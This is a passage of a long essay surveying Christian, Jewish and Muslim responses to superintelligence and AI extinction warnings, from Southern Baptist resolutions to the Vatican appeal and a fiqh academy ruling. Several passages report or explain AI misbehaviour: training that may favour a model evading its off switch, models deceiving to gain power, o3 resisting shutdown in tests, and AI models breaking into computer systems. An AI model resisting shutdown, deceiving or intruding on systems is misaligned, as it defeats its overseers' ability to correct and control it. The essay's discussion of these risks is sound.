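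A more modest version of the premise avoids this problem. Creatures cannot foresee everything, so they should not take irreversible steps without understanding the results. On this view developers must show that superintelligence is safe before building it, which is close to what the Statement's signers want. One signer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, told Hardin that the proposal "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Christians who argue from stewardship or the limits of foresight can accept that description. Those who see superintelligence as an idol, a second Babel or a replacement for humanity want a permanent refusal, which the Statement does not call for.

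### What Southern Baptists have taught since 2019

The 2019 principles contained the stewardship premise but no call for a ban. The text had about 65 initial endorsers when it was released in Washington, including the president of the Southern Baptist Convention, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019). Each of the twelve articles pairs an affirmation with a denial, and the tone is hopeful. The signers say in Article 2 that people should develop technology to relieve suffering, and in Article 12 that they "do not fear what is to come", because nothing humans create can thwart God's plan.

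Tripp Parker, a machine learning leader at Amazon who reviewed the text before publication, found it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the development of AI. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to argue against superintelligence, because the case for stopping developers rests partly on the belief that pride, greed and fear of rivals will make them careless.

The Southern Baptist Convention's 2023 resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, went a little further. In it, the messengers complained that developers often build technologies merely for profit and efficiency, at a grave cost to human dignity. They wanted government leaders to "regulate" the technologies as well as use them carefully, but they did not ask anyone to stop building them. The Christian Post reported that they approved the text overwhelmingly. They also chose to approach AI with "eschatological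 hope" (hope based on how God will bring history to its end) "rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection".

After that, Southern Baptist leaders wrote mostly about AI in churches. The ERLC's guide, published in September 2025, starts from the view that AI "is here to stay" and covers practical cases, such as a church planter who uses AI to outline sermons and a lonely teenager who has grown attached to a chatbot. The advice is often strict. For example, the ERLC considers it broadly unwise and unethical for a pastor to let AI replace the hard work of preparing a sermon.

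In April 2026 Southern Baptist pastors, professors and officials met in Tennessee to draft the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) for Lifeway, the Southern Baptist Convention's publishing arm. The statement says that "we happily embrace our God-ordained limits" and that Christians must not blur the line between humanity and machine. Either claim could support a case against superintelligence, but the statement applies them to preaching, counselling, privacy and missions, and does not mention superintelligence.

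The messengers who met in Orlando that June did not take it up either. Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) lists eleven resolutions, none of them on advanced AI. Southern Baptist teaching has become much more specific about how pastors may use chatbots, but it has hardly changed on the most powerful systems since 2019. One likely reason is that pastors need advice about sermons every week, while few have to decide whether to build superintelligence.

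### The May 2025 letter to President Trump

Other evangelical leaders did object to superintelligence, in an open letter to Donald Trump dated 21 May 2025. Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, led the effort. Moore served on Trump's evangelical executive board during his first presidential campaign, and Rodriguez spoke at Trump's 2017 inauguration, according to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*.

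The Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) opens with praise for Trump. The signers call him "the AI President" and believe that he leads the world "by Divine Providence". They describe themselves as pro-science and in favour of economic growth, and they want AI development to accelerate responsibly.

Near the end, they say they want AI tools for medicine and other practical uses but reject "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They add that an intelligence surpassing human capabilities would raise profound theological questions, but they do not argue from doctrine. They come closest when they remark that virtually all religions warn against a world without work, or one in which people live without guardrails.

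Their requests are mild. They suggest that Trump convene an advisory council, or use an existing body, so that people whose main motive is not commercial can consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They also hope that the government is stopping "nefarious actors" from using AI to do harm. They do not request a prohibition, a pause or a law, so Trump could have granted every request without stopping any company from building the machines they oppose.

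Reports differ on how many people signed. Perrigo named two signatories, Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* counted about a dozen, and Fox News counted 18 the following week. The web page later listed 32 names. The number probably grew because other religious leaders can sign through a form on the page.

The letter's influence depends much less on how many people signed it than on a few names near the top, such as Doug Clay, the general superintendent of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. Signatories further down include a retired Church of England vicar, a Latter-day Saint and a man who identifies himself only as "Christian and father".

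The Future of Life Institute hosted the letter on its website, and its representatives sent the text to journalists, as Perrigo reported. According to the institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, Moore launched the letter at an event at the Catholic University of America, where he sat on a panel with the institute's president, Max Tegmark.

### Winning the race without building superintelligence

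The signers' position looks inconsistent because they object to superintelligence but tell Trump that America must win the AI race: "There is no alternative." Several of the leading companies say that they are racing towards superintelligence. Trump, too, had embraced a race with China to reach artificial general intelligence first, as Perrigo pointed out, and his adviser David Sacks had warned that regulation could lose America its position.

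Moore told the Christian Post that he was "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". He wants the United States to innovate faster than any other country so that it and its allies dominate the new age, but he also wants real plans for managing the dangers, including "uncontrollable machines". He thinks "bad, paranoid policy" stopped nuclear power in the United States for 30 years, and he does not want the same to happen to AI.

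A person can consistently want a country to lead in medical AI and to refuse to build the autonomous machine that Moore fears. But AI tools often become more useful as they become more independent. A program that can run a whole drug-discovery project alone is more valuable than one that needs a chemist at every step, and it is also closer to that machine, so someone has to decide where to stop. Moore's proposed council, independent of lobbyists and not driven by profit, might be well suited to recommend a stopping point, but companies could ignore its advice unless the government made it binding.

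Foreign competition is a harder problem for Moore. If China were about to build superintelligence, an America that had built only AI tools would seem to be losing, and the signers have told Trump that America must not lose. Moore could best reply that a machine nobody can control would endanger its makers as much as their rivals, so nobody would win by building it. The signers come close to this argument when they write that victory must not come "at any cost", but they don't say what America should do if a rival is willing to take that risk.

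The praise may have been tactical, because a letter that began by attacking Trump's policy would probably have gone unread. But a president who had already decided to develop AI as fast as possible could also take the praise as approval.

### The Vatican workshop's appeal

A group that met in Rome on 12 September 2025 went much further. The World Meeting on Human Fraternity, whose promoters included the Fratelli Tutti Foundation and St Peter's Basilica, held 15 roundtables on subjects from agriculture to sport, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025). Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, assembled the one on AI.

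The result was Benanti, Bengio, Belisario and colleagues' *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025). Most of the 18 drafters were scientists, writers or technologists rather than clergy. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with Tegmark and the musician will.i.am. Although the Vatican was the setting, the drafters described themselves as an independent roundtable and addressed the appeal to Pope Leo, among others.

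Under the heading of AI as "a tool, not an authority", the drafters call for an outright legal ban on uncontrollable systems and for no development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public clearly consents. They also want a binding international treaty, enforced by an independent body. The treaty would answer the question Moore and Rodriguez left open, because it would give a country that stopped some assurance that its rivals had stopped too.

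The full text, also available as *Fraternity in the age of AI*, does not mention God. It appeals to human dignity and to the human capacity for moral reasoning and for truth and beauty. This language suits Catholics, but atheists could also sign it, and some probably did. Part of the wording reappeared the following month in the Statement on Superintelligence, including the requirement that superintelligence "be done safely and controllably".

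Tegmark told Religion News Service that he would be "delighted" if the pope wrote an encyclical saying that AI should be "our tool, not our master". Pope Leo published an encyclical on AI eight months later, but he called for a slower pace rather than a prohibition on building superintelligence.

### Benanti's argument

Many of the demands in Benanti's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, an essay for the AI publication Transformer, closely follow the Rome appeal, but he adds a theological argument. He writes that wisdom and moral reasoning are "qualities of the soul", a "divine spark" that no computation can produce, and that confusing data processing with wisdom is a "grave spiritual and ontological error". He also argues that an algorithm cannot bear moral responsibility, so giving it authority over people would create "a new, lifeless authority". In his view, AI must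 therefore remain a tool, and nobody should develop superintelligence without scientific consensus and public consent.

One reader commented below the essay that even if humans have souls and machines do not, nobody knows what souls do, so we cannot infer from the doctrine what machines will be unable to do. This is a good objection to the view that a soulless machine must be harmless. It is weaker against Benanti, who allows that AI might reach the benchmarks of general intelligence. He fears great power without wisdom, so his argument becomes more urgent if the machine is very capable.

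Another reader accused Benanti of condemning future AI systems to "eternal slavery". Benanti denies them rights because, he says, rights belong only to beings "capable of duties and moral reflection". This cannot be the whole reason, because a newborn baby has rights and no duties. A Catholic would say the baby has rights because it is human. Benanti would do better to rely on that argument, though it would not persuade anyone who thinks a machine might suffer.

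### The religious signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence

Moore and Benanti both signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, as did Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Moore had urged Trump to win the AI race, while Benanti had helped draft an appeal against such races. They could both sign because the one-sentence statement leaves the reasons to the signers. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, about 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

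Moore's position had hardened since May. In his comment on the Statement, he went beyond the letter by calling such machines immoral and unnecessary, and he now supported a prohibition, which he had not requested from Trump.

Kim's published reason for signing is milder than the text he signed. He told Hardin that racing to superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters" could undermine AI's potential to relieve suffering, and that people should not rush to build machines they cannot control. Someone could agree with both points and want only good rules and a slower pace.

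The day after the Statement's launch, Kim and Moore were among the Christian and Jewish leaders who signed a joint statement in Rome on keeping AI under human control (Christian Daily, *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*). The American Security Foundation hosted the meeting. In a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article, *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026) describes the joint statement's five principles as a "moral architecture" and writes that "we must shape AI before it shapes us". That is good advice for AI systems that people can still correct, but if superintelligence would be beyond correction, as Jones believes, people could shape it only before it is built.

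## Believers who doubt the extinction warning

Jones and Benanti think a superintelligence could escape human control. Many other believers think the extinction warnings are wrong or distract from a more serious danger. Some trust God to keep the human race alive. Others say that a machine has no mind and so cannot rebel, or they worry more about people worshipping and misusing AI. Some preachers do expect the world to end, but in the way the Bible foretells.

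### Providence

On 30 May 2023, some 350 AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two days later, in *The Briefing*, the Southern Baptist seminary president Albert Mohler (2023) argued that no AI disaster will end the human race, because God controls the universe he made and history will unfold as he has decreed and as scripture reveals. Mohler also saw pride in the belief that people could destroy the earth.

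Some smaller churches reach the same conclusion from prophecy. In Life, Hope & Truth's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Tim Groves, a deacon in the Church of God, a Worldwide Association, cites Matthew 24, where Jesus foretells a time so terrible that nobody would survive if God did not cut it short. Groves infers that humanity will come to the brink of extinction and that God will then step in. United Church of God's *Will Artificial Intelligence Destroy Mankind?* also teaches that God will not let people destroy themselves completely. Both churches descend from Herbert Armstrong's Worldwide Church of God, so their views are not independent, but more mainstream evangelicals share their confidence. The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026) says that Jesus Christ has the final word and discusses how Christians can use the technology to spread the gospel.

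Neither Mohler nor Groves thinks AI is harmless. Groves accepts that AI could go rogue or, in the wrong hands, kill millions of people. Mohler compares the 350 signatories to children who tell the adult in charge of a playground that they have started something they can't finish. The adult would step in with rules and authority. Mohler finds the signatories disingenuous because they asked the government to stop them while saying they would carry on in case someone else got there first.

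*Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, by a Catholic priest studying for a doctorate at Durham University, argues that trust in providence is no longer enough. He grants that Jesus told his followers not to worry about tomorrow, but argues that this advice suited generations who could do almost nothing to affect humanity's survival. Since the first atomic test in July 1945, people have been able to destroy humanity. He draws on theologians who hold that God has not fixed the date of the end of the world, and that it depends partly on what people do. The early Christian writer Tertullian said that Christians prayed for the end to be delayed. If human choices can alter the date, the priest reasons, Christians cannot assume that Christ would return just in time to rescue a species that was destroying itself.

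A former Catholic who commented on the essay argued that Christianity rules out human extinction before Christ's return. The creeds say that Christ will judge "the living and the dead", and St Paul expects some believers to be alive when Christ returns. The commenter's reading of the texts is the plainer one, and most Christians who hold to the creeds will probably agree with him.

But a few thousand survivors would be enough to fulfil the promise. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent, because it would also destroy all future generations. Believers in providence can rule out that extra loss, which mattered most to Parfit, but not the deaths of billions, which most people would think reason enough to act. The promise also does not obviously rule out a long period in which people survive under the control of machines.

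Belief in providence does not always make people passive. Mohler holds that belief and is a prominent opponent of abortion. He calls the stewardship of human life "the entire logic of the pro-life movement", whose members have worked for decades and spent a great deal of money rather than leave the matter to God. He is also thankful that the Allies got the atomic bomb rather than the Nazis, although he believes God was in control either way. In the spring of 2020, some American pastors kept their churches open because they trusted God to protect worshippers from the coronavirus, but most closed them. Belief in providence is compatible with both responses, so it cannot by itself explain why a church ignores AI.

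Belief in providence may still lead believers to give AI a lower priority. Mohler groups the extinction warning with Cold War films about nuclear war, fears of overpopulation and many claims about climate change. A listener could easily conclude that this alarm will pass too. Overpopulation is his best example, since he now thinks the world has too few babies. Nuclear war is a weaker example, because governments worked hard to avoid it, so the fact that it hasn't happened doesn't show that the alarm was false.

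Mohler thinks it is proud to believe we could destroy ourselves, but Riedener (2022), in *Human extinction from a Thomist perspective*, draws on Thomas Aquinas to argue that actually doing so would be a radical form of hubris and a complete failure to fulfil our God-given nature. On that view, a Christian has a religious reason to treat self-extinction as especially grave.

### Machines without minds

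The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel, a founder of the Oxford Centre for Mission Studies, told a webinar in October 2026 that AI cannot become conscious in the way humans are. Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* reports that he regards AI as a machine for processing information. Mohler told Decision's *Q & A* that manipulating data is different from having intelligence. Groves argues that human thought requires a "spirit in man" that only God can give, and that AI cannot develop a conscience without it.

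Samuel does not rule out the possibility that AI could rebel. He warned that technology could end up ruling the people it was meant to serve, and he linked reports of AI systems breaking their designers' rules to the biblical story of human disobedience.

Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian and computer scientist, writes that a computer has "no consciousness, no emotions, no will of its own". Peters (2025) reports in *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity* that Herzfeld does not fear a Frankenstein's monster that makes humans extinct. She wants people to treat AI as a tool so that they do not mistake it for a person.

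In the Bible, rebellion is a moral act by someone who knows whom he is defying, so a machine without a mind cannot rebel in that sense. AI researchers worry about a system that takes steps its makers do not want and cannot stop. The 2023 statement compared AI to pandemics, and an AI system, like a virus, could do harm without having a mind.

Such behaviour could come about through ordinary training. Developers reward a model for behaviour they like, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. If they reward it for finishing tasks, switching it off halfway through a task prevents it from earning that reward, so training may favour a model that finds a way around the off switch. This could happen even if the model has no feelings.

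Peters, a Lutheran theologian, describes two ways AI alignment can fail. In outer alignment failure, developers reward the wrong thing. In inner alignment failure, they reward the right thing, but the model still pursues some other goal when circumstances change, and it might deceive people to gain power. Peters suspects that a machine able to scheme would have something like moral intelligence. In Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025), he wonders whether a self was emerging in o3, an OpenAI model that resisted shutdown in tests by the nonprofit Palisade Research.

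Peters is more worried than Herzfeld and signed the May 2025 letter to Trump, but both connect disobedience with having a self. The training example suggests that a machine could disobey without one. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into real computer systems in the summer of 2026 did the same damage whether or not they were conscious. If Groves is right that AI can never have a conscience, that is another reason for concern, because conscience helps restrain powerful people.

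Another argument is that AI could never become capable enough to threaten us. GotQuestions, a popular evangelical website, calls Gödel's incompleteness theorem a powerful argument that a system can never become more capable than its originator. But the theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, is about the limits of proof. It applies to any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic and that a procedure could list. Some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from such a set. The theorem doesn't address whether a system can surpass its maker. People already build programs that outperform them at the tasks they set, without fully understanding their own brains.

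Some Christians think it is a mistake to defend human worth by arguing that AI lacks human abilities. An essay from the Theopolis Institute criticises believers who "desperately attempt to prove" that AI does not really understand or create, because they accept a comparison based on ability, in which machines might one day surpass humans. A Christian who thinks human worth does not depend on ability has no theological stake in what AI can do, and can leave that question to engineers.

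### Idolatry and misuse

James McGrath, a New Testament scholar who blogs about religion, worries about AI but not about an AI revolt. In Patheos' *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), he wrote that his big concern is that humans "will treat the work of their hands as divine". A week later, in Patheos' *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he denied that the latest incidents resembled Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, and said the threat comes from the humans who control AI.

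In *AI-dolatry*, Douglas Wilson, a conservative Reformed pastor in Idaho, shows how such worship might begin. He asked the chatbot Grok to play "the God of evangelical theology", and it did so at length and in the first person. It also complied when he asked it to comfort a discouraged high school student as the Holy Spirit. He observed that Grok's makers had built in limits against helping with crimes but none against impersonating God. He imagines an enterprising church whose members put on virtual reality goggles and pray to an orthodox-sounding "godbot", while other denominations fail to object because the service resembles what they already do.

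Wilson divides idols into those that believers must destroy, such as a statue of Baal, and those they must put in their proper place, such as money. He puts AI in the second group, so he accepts lawful uses of it, and his remedy is to reform worship. A pastor can start on that right away but can do very little about how the next model is trained. This may be part of why the idolatry argument appeals to clergy.

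Concerns about idolatry and misuse give little reason to dismiss the risk of losing control of AI. People who regard a machine as a god are likely to let it make their decisions, and they will be slow to switch it off. McGrath's concern about who holds the keys is a good reason to watch the people who run AI companies, and researchers who fear extinction also blame those people for racing to build systems they don't understand. But being in charge of an AI system only helps if the system can be controlled.

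The British Christian charity CARE considers both kinds of danger. It starts from the 2023 extinction statement and discusses "malevolent" AI, which acts in its own interests and against humanity, as well as AI that people misapply or manipulate. McGrath may be right that worship and misuse are more likely than revolt, but a church that agreed with him could still support precautions against revolt, just as people insure their houses against fires they do not expect.

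### AI in the Book of Revelation

Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, opened a recent sermon with the Book of Revelation and told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". Higgins (2026), in *AI Has a God Problem*, reports that questions from the congregation prompted the sermon. In about 50 years of preaching, Hutchinson had heard more anxiety about AI than about war or the economy. He does not think the researchers' warnings compete with his own, and said that the more doom people hear, the more they conclude that "the preacher must have been right".

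The passages that preachers apply to AI come mostly from Revelation 13, in which a beast rules the world, a false prophet makes an image of it that can speak, and nobody may buy or sell without the beast's mark. GotQuestions finds no technological singularity (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) in Revelation, but says AI might make the talking image and the mark possible. Groves expects two human leaders to cause the final war, with AI perhaps playing a part. Wilson is sure that something people will call the singularity is coming, and that it will turn out to be "a lying spirit".

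These readings are hard to test. Believers have matched biblical prophecies to so many earlier inventions that an apparent match with AI is little evidence about AI. Groves and the United Church of God both cite Daniel 12:4, which says that "many shall run to and fro, and knowledge shall increase" at the time of the end. Readers in the nineteenth century applied the same verse to railways, and some in the twentieth saw the mark of the beast in barcodes.

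Belief that the world will soon end can lead to political action as well as withdrawal, even though there may seem little point in repairing a world that is about to end. The nineteenth-century evangelist Dwight L. Moody compared the world to a wrecked ship and said God had given him a lifeboat to save whom he could. He worked tirelessly at saving souls rather than repairing the world. Jerry Falwell also expected Christ to return soon, but in 1979 he founded the Moral Majority, one of the most effective religious lobbies in American history.

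Groves is the calmest of the writers on AI and tells readers they need not fear an AI doomsday. Hutchinson and Wilson are alarmed. Wilson belongs to a school that expects the church to flourish before Christ returns, which may be why his alarm leads to a programme of reform. Believers' responses seem to depend largely on whether they see AI as a sign that God's plan is on schedule, in which case they can watch and pray, or as a false god that people are building now, which they can refuse.

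### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data company Palantir, uses the end times to argue against slowing technology down. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power over the world shortly before Christ returns. Thiel discussed who the Antichrist might be and the danger of slowing technology in a lecture at Cambridge, according to a Times report carried by TORCH, a humanities centre at Oxford. His candidates have included people like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI-driven extinction for two decades.

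Thiel agrees that technology has made catastrophe possible, but he argues that frightened people will accept almost any authority that promises them safety. St Paul warned that sudden destruction comes just when people are saying "peace and safety". An authority able to stop dangerous science everywhere would have to govern the whole world, and nobody could escape it. In his view, people who talk constantly about extinction therefore prepare the way for a global tyranny, whatever their intentions. In Peters's summary, published by Patheos, Thiel wants rapid technological advance but "fears playing into the hands of the Antichrist".

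Thiel's fear applies to the Rome appeal of September 2025, which called for a binding treaty with an independent body to enforce it. A body strong enough to stop every AI developer might abuse its power, as secular critics of global regulation also argue. But countries already ban chemical weapons by treaty and let inspectors into factories, and this has not led to a world government. A treaty on the largest AI systems could be similarly narrow.

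Thiel's argument also addresses the danger of stopping AI, not whether AI itself is dangerous. If superintelligence would kill everyone, it would do so even if the people warning about it were preparing the way for a tyrant. And a company that controlled a superintelligence might rule the world more thoroughly than any treaty body. Hutchinson, Wilson and Thiel all appeal to Christian prophecy, but the first two fear AI as a false god while Thiel fears the people who would stop it, so anyone deciding whether to slow AI down will need other grounds. Although it does not make his reading wrong, Thiel has a reason to prefer it because of his investments.

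### Is AI risk itself a religion?

Critics of the extinction warning often call it a religion in disguise. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* mocks a story in which a godlike machine arrives in 2027, the faithful upload their minds and everyone else suffers "the robot apocalypse". Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the old promise of paradise in the hope that technology will fix a broken world and free people from death. Woodward (2026), in the Religion News Service podcast *Building God, Fearing Doom*, describes "a theology of sorts" in Silicon Valley that includes both people who expect salvation and those who expect catastrophe.

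The religion scholar Beth Singler thinks people in AI enjoy discussing the big questions while ignoring the religions that have long discussed them. She told Brickell in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion* that they tend to see religious practice as an irrational leftover from an earlier stage of civilisation. She is criticising their lack of self-knowledge, and she could be right about that whether or not their forecasts are correct.

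Others doubt the warning because prophets have announced many times that a godlike being is coming, that those who prepare will enter paradise and that everyone else will perish. The world has not ended, so these believers expect the next such announcement to be wrong too. This is a fair reason to start out sceptical, especially of anyone who predicts only paradise or destruction and no ordinary outcome in between.

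However, the argument depends on which past forecasts one counts. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords that he had a "nightmare vision" of St Paul's and the British Museum as rubble surrounded by corpses. He sounded like a prophet, and within a decade two countries had hydrogen bombs that could have caused such destruction. Researchers can also check a forecast about AI, unlike a vision, by testing whether models deceive people or evade shutdown. The resemblance to religion may explain why some people find a forecast attractive, but finding out whether it is true requires examining the AI systems themselves.

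The charge is also awkward for believers to make. A pastor who dismisses superintelligence because it sounds like the Second Coming gives his congregation a reason to doubt that doctrine too. Jones uses the charge more carefully. He calls transhumanism a "pseudoreligion" and says that in Silicon Valley "that fringe is king", but he does so to explain why people want to build superintelligence, and he still thinks the danger is real.

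Russell Moore (2026), in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, applies similar reasoning to the people giving the warnings. Moore, an evangelical writer at Christianity Today and no ally of the technology industry, points out that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree their systems are almost beyond human control, and asks why nobody cares. Christians may have good reasons to dislike these executives and their hopes of immortality, but they would still need to find out whether the executives are right about their own machines.

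## Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist responses

Nobody speaks for all Jews, Muslims, Hindus or Buddhists as the pope speaks for Catholics. Each tradition has scholars, councils or monasteries with authority over some believers, and a few of these bodies have ruled on AI. Their rulings mostly concern everyday questions, such as whether a chatbot may give answers about religious law. Most of the writing about superintelligence comes from individuals. Several of them contributed to a series of guest essays on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. These essays show how a believer can reason about advanced AI from within a tradition, but they are weak evidence of how common that reasoning is.

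### Judaism and the golem

Rabbis usually decide a new question of Jewish law by finding similar cases in the Talmud, the record of early rabbinic argument, and in later rulings. The rabbi considers whether the differences between the old cases and the new one matter, then writes an answer, called a responsum, to the person who asked. It binds people who accept his authority, and other rabbis may follow it or argue with it.

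The nearest Jewish precedent for artificial beings is the golem, a figure in human shape that a learned person brings to life. In the Talmud, the sage Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, and when he cannot answer, Zeira concludes that a colleague made him and tells him to return to his dust.

Around 1700, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi considered whether a golem could count towards the ten men required for communal prayer. People said that his own ancestor, Elijah of Chelm, had made one. Ashkenazi concluded that a golem could not count, because Zeira would not have destroyed a creature that could serve a holy purpose by making up the ten. He also argued that Zeira had not committed murder, since he read Genesis 9:6, the verse against murder, as protecting only a human who had formed inside another human.

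Zeira's and Ashkenazi's tests would give different results for AI. Zeira noticed that the creature could not speak, and a chatbot would pass that test easily. Ashkenazi's reading of Genesis depends on birth, so it would exclude every machine, however capable. A rabbi ruling on AI today would have to decide which of these differences matters.

Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, passed on a story about Elijah's golem. It kept growing, and Elijah feared it would destroy the world. He removed the name of God that gave it life, and the golem scarred his face as he did. The story is a legend with no legal force, but AI researchers would recognise the problem that a creation can become harder to switch off the longer its maker waits.

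Rabbinical bodies have begun to rule on AI. In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism, one of the main American denominations, approved a responsum (a written legal opinion) by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on whether Jews are answerable for work a machine does for them on the Sabbath, and whether a robot could perform a religious duty. Some Haredi (strictly Orthodox) rabbis have since restricted their followers' use of AI. But no major rabbinical body appears to have taken a position on the risk of human extinction from AI, or on whether anyone may build superintelligence.

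### Kalman's case for a distinct Jewish ethics

David Zvi Kalman, a research fellow at the Shalom Hartman Institute, a Jewish research centre, thinks religious leaders too often say what everyone already believes. In *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say*, Kalman (2024) gives the example of a faith that opposes using AI to exploit the vulnerable, which doesn't need a religion to say it because everyone already agrees. He looks instead for places where Jews might disagree with other believers.

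Kalman's main example is the image of God. He reads Southern Baptists as reserving it for biological humans and denying personhood to every AI system. He thinks Jewish thought also gives weight to humanlike behaviour and allows degrees of personhood in borderline cases, an approach he also sees in Jewish law on abortion. He would therefore seriously consider giving some level of personhood to machines that present themselves as people. He believes this would protect humans, because people who decide that an ability is worth little once a machine has it may also think less of a person with that ability.

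Kalman admits that someone could use his view to dehumanise people with disabilities, so he keeps biological humanity as part of the test. His colleague Persico, in *What the Pope Is Telling Us*, shares the Vatican's worry about basing human worth on intelligence alone. Including biology helps Kalman avoid the worst of this problem, but a superintelligence could still outdo every human on the behavioural half of his test. He concedes that the view needs more work. Ashkenazi's ruling is an awkward precedent for him because it made birth decisive.

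Kalman's other distinctive idea is to compare AI developers, who worry that their creation will go wrong, with God, who gave people commandments at Sinai and has watched them struggle to obey ever since. Developers call this "the alignment problem", he writes, and Jews call it "all of history". He concludes that developers should feel trepidation and take extreme care, but he does not call for a prohibition. His comparison could support one, because God can survive human disobedience but people might not survive a disobedient superintelligence.

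It is hard to judge how far a Jewish ethics of AI is emerging. Kalman denies that his essay defines a uniquely Jewish perspective, because Judaism is decentralised and most of its leaders do not yet understand the technology well enough. J. Weekly describes him as "a lonely voice" in the first couple of years after ChatGPT appeared, when very few other Jews were speaking about AI with authority. In *Jews Aren't Loud Enough about AI* (2024), he urged Jews to discuss the subject in language that outsiders could understand.

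More Jewish writers joined the discussion after Leo's encyclical, but not all of them have taken up his questions. Amati, in *What Can AI Do for Us?*, observes that Jewish communities already use AI and asks whether they will shape it according to Jewish values or adopt it passively. JNS's *The creeping dangers of AI* quotes Rabbi Jacob J. Schachter, who thinks Jews should embrace new technology and put it to good use, as they did with printing. Both views are mainly about using AI well, and neither implies that superintelligence is safe.

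### How Muslim jurists judge a new technology

Muslim jurists generally presume that a new thing is permissible unless they find a reason in Islamic law to forbid it, but they have to understand what it is before they can judge it. In the early twentieth century, some influential Saudi scholars feared that radio was sorcery because they heard voices without bodies. King Abdulaziz had reciters in Mecca read the Quran over the air while the scholars listened in Riyadh, about 850 kilometres away, and this helped persuade them that radio was a tool.

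AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) tell this story in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* and apply the methods of fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence, to AI. They wrote for the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation, so their paper is scholarship and not a ruling. If the law clearly prohibits an act, its benefits cannot make it permissible. Otherwise jurists weigh benefits against harms by considering five things the law exists to protect: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property.

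Two rules make Islamic jurists cautious when they weigh harms against benefits. Preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits, and jurists may also "block the means" by forbidding something harmless in itself because it could lead to serious harm later.

The paper's worked example is whether AI should issue fatwas. There are about 1.9 billion Muslims and too few qualified scholars, so some people would have no guidance without a chatbot. But AI can misapply a ruling in a way that sounds convincing, and it cannot answer to God or to the community for its reasoning. AbuTaleb and colleagues treat easier access as an improvement rather than a necessity, whereas they see false guidance as damaging religion itself. They conclude that AI may search texts and pass on settled rulings but may not issue fatwas on its own.

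Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* reaches much the same conclusion, that AI may support a mufti (a scholar who issues fatwas) but never take over his role. The tenth world conference of fatwa bodies, held in Cairo in August 2025, had a track on AI in institutional fatwa work. *The Reality of Fatwa in the United States* (Abouseif, 2025), written for that track, examined the American case.

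### The fiqh academy's ruling of May 2025

The broadest Islamic ruling on AI comes from the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a body of 57 states. The academy's *Academy News Issue N57* (2025) reports that its council of scholars met in Doha in May 2025 and considered twelve subjects, including AI, child welfare and digital games. The academy's rulings carry weight with other scholars, but it cannot enforce them.

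In the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the council declares that developing and using AI is permissible by default, subject to six conditions:

- The purpose, use, funding and outcomes of AI must be lawful.
- AI must bring benefit and prevent harm.
- It must not insult religions or their symbols.
- It must protect information and preserve public and private rights.
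- It must not threaten individual, social or national security.
- Its use must be honest, properly documented and transparent.

The council also recommended studying whether AI should have legal personality, an idea Leo rejected outright the following year. AbuTaleb and colleagues in effect reject it too, arguing that AI has no will and so cannot be liable for harm, and that the people who design, deploy or use it are liable instead.

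The resolution does not mention superintelligence or extinction, and no other major Islamic body appears to have taken a position on either. A jurist could argue that a system nobody can control violates the condition on security because it would threaten every individual and nation, but the academy's starting point puts the burden of proof on the jurist.

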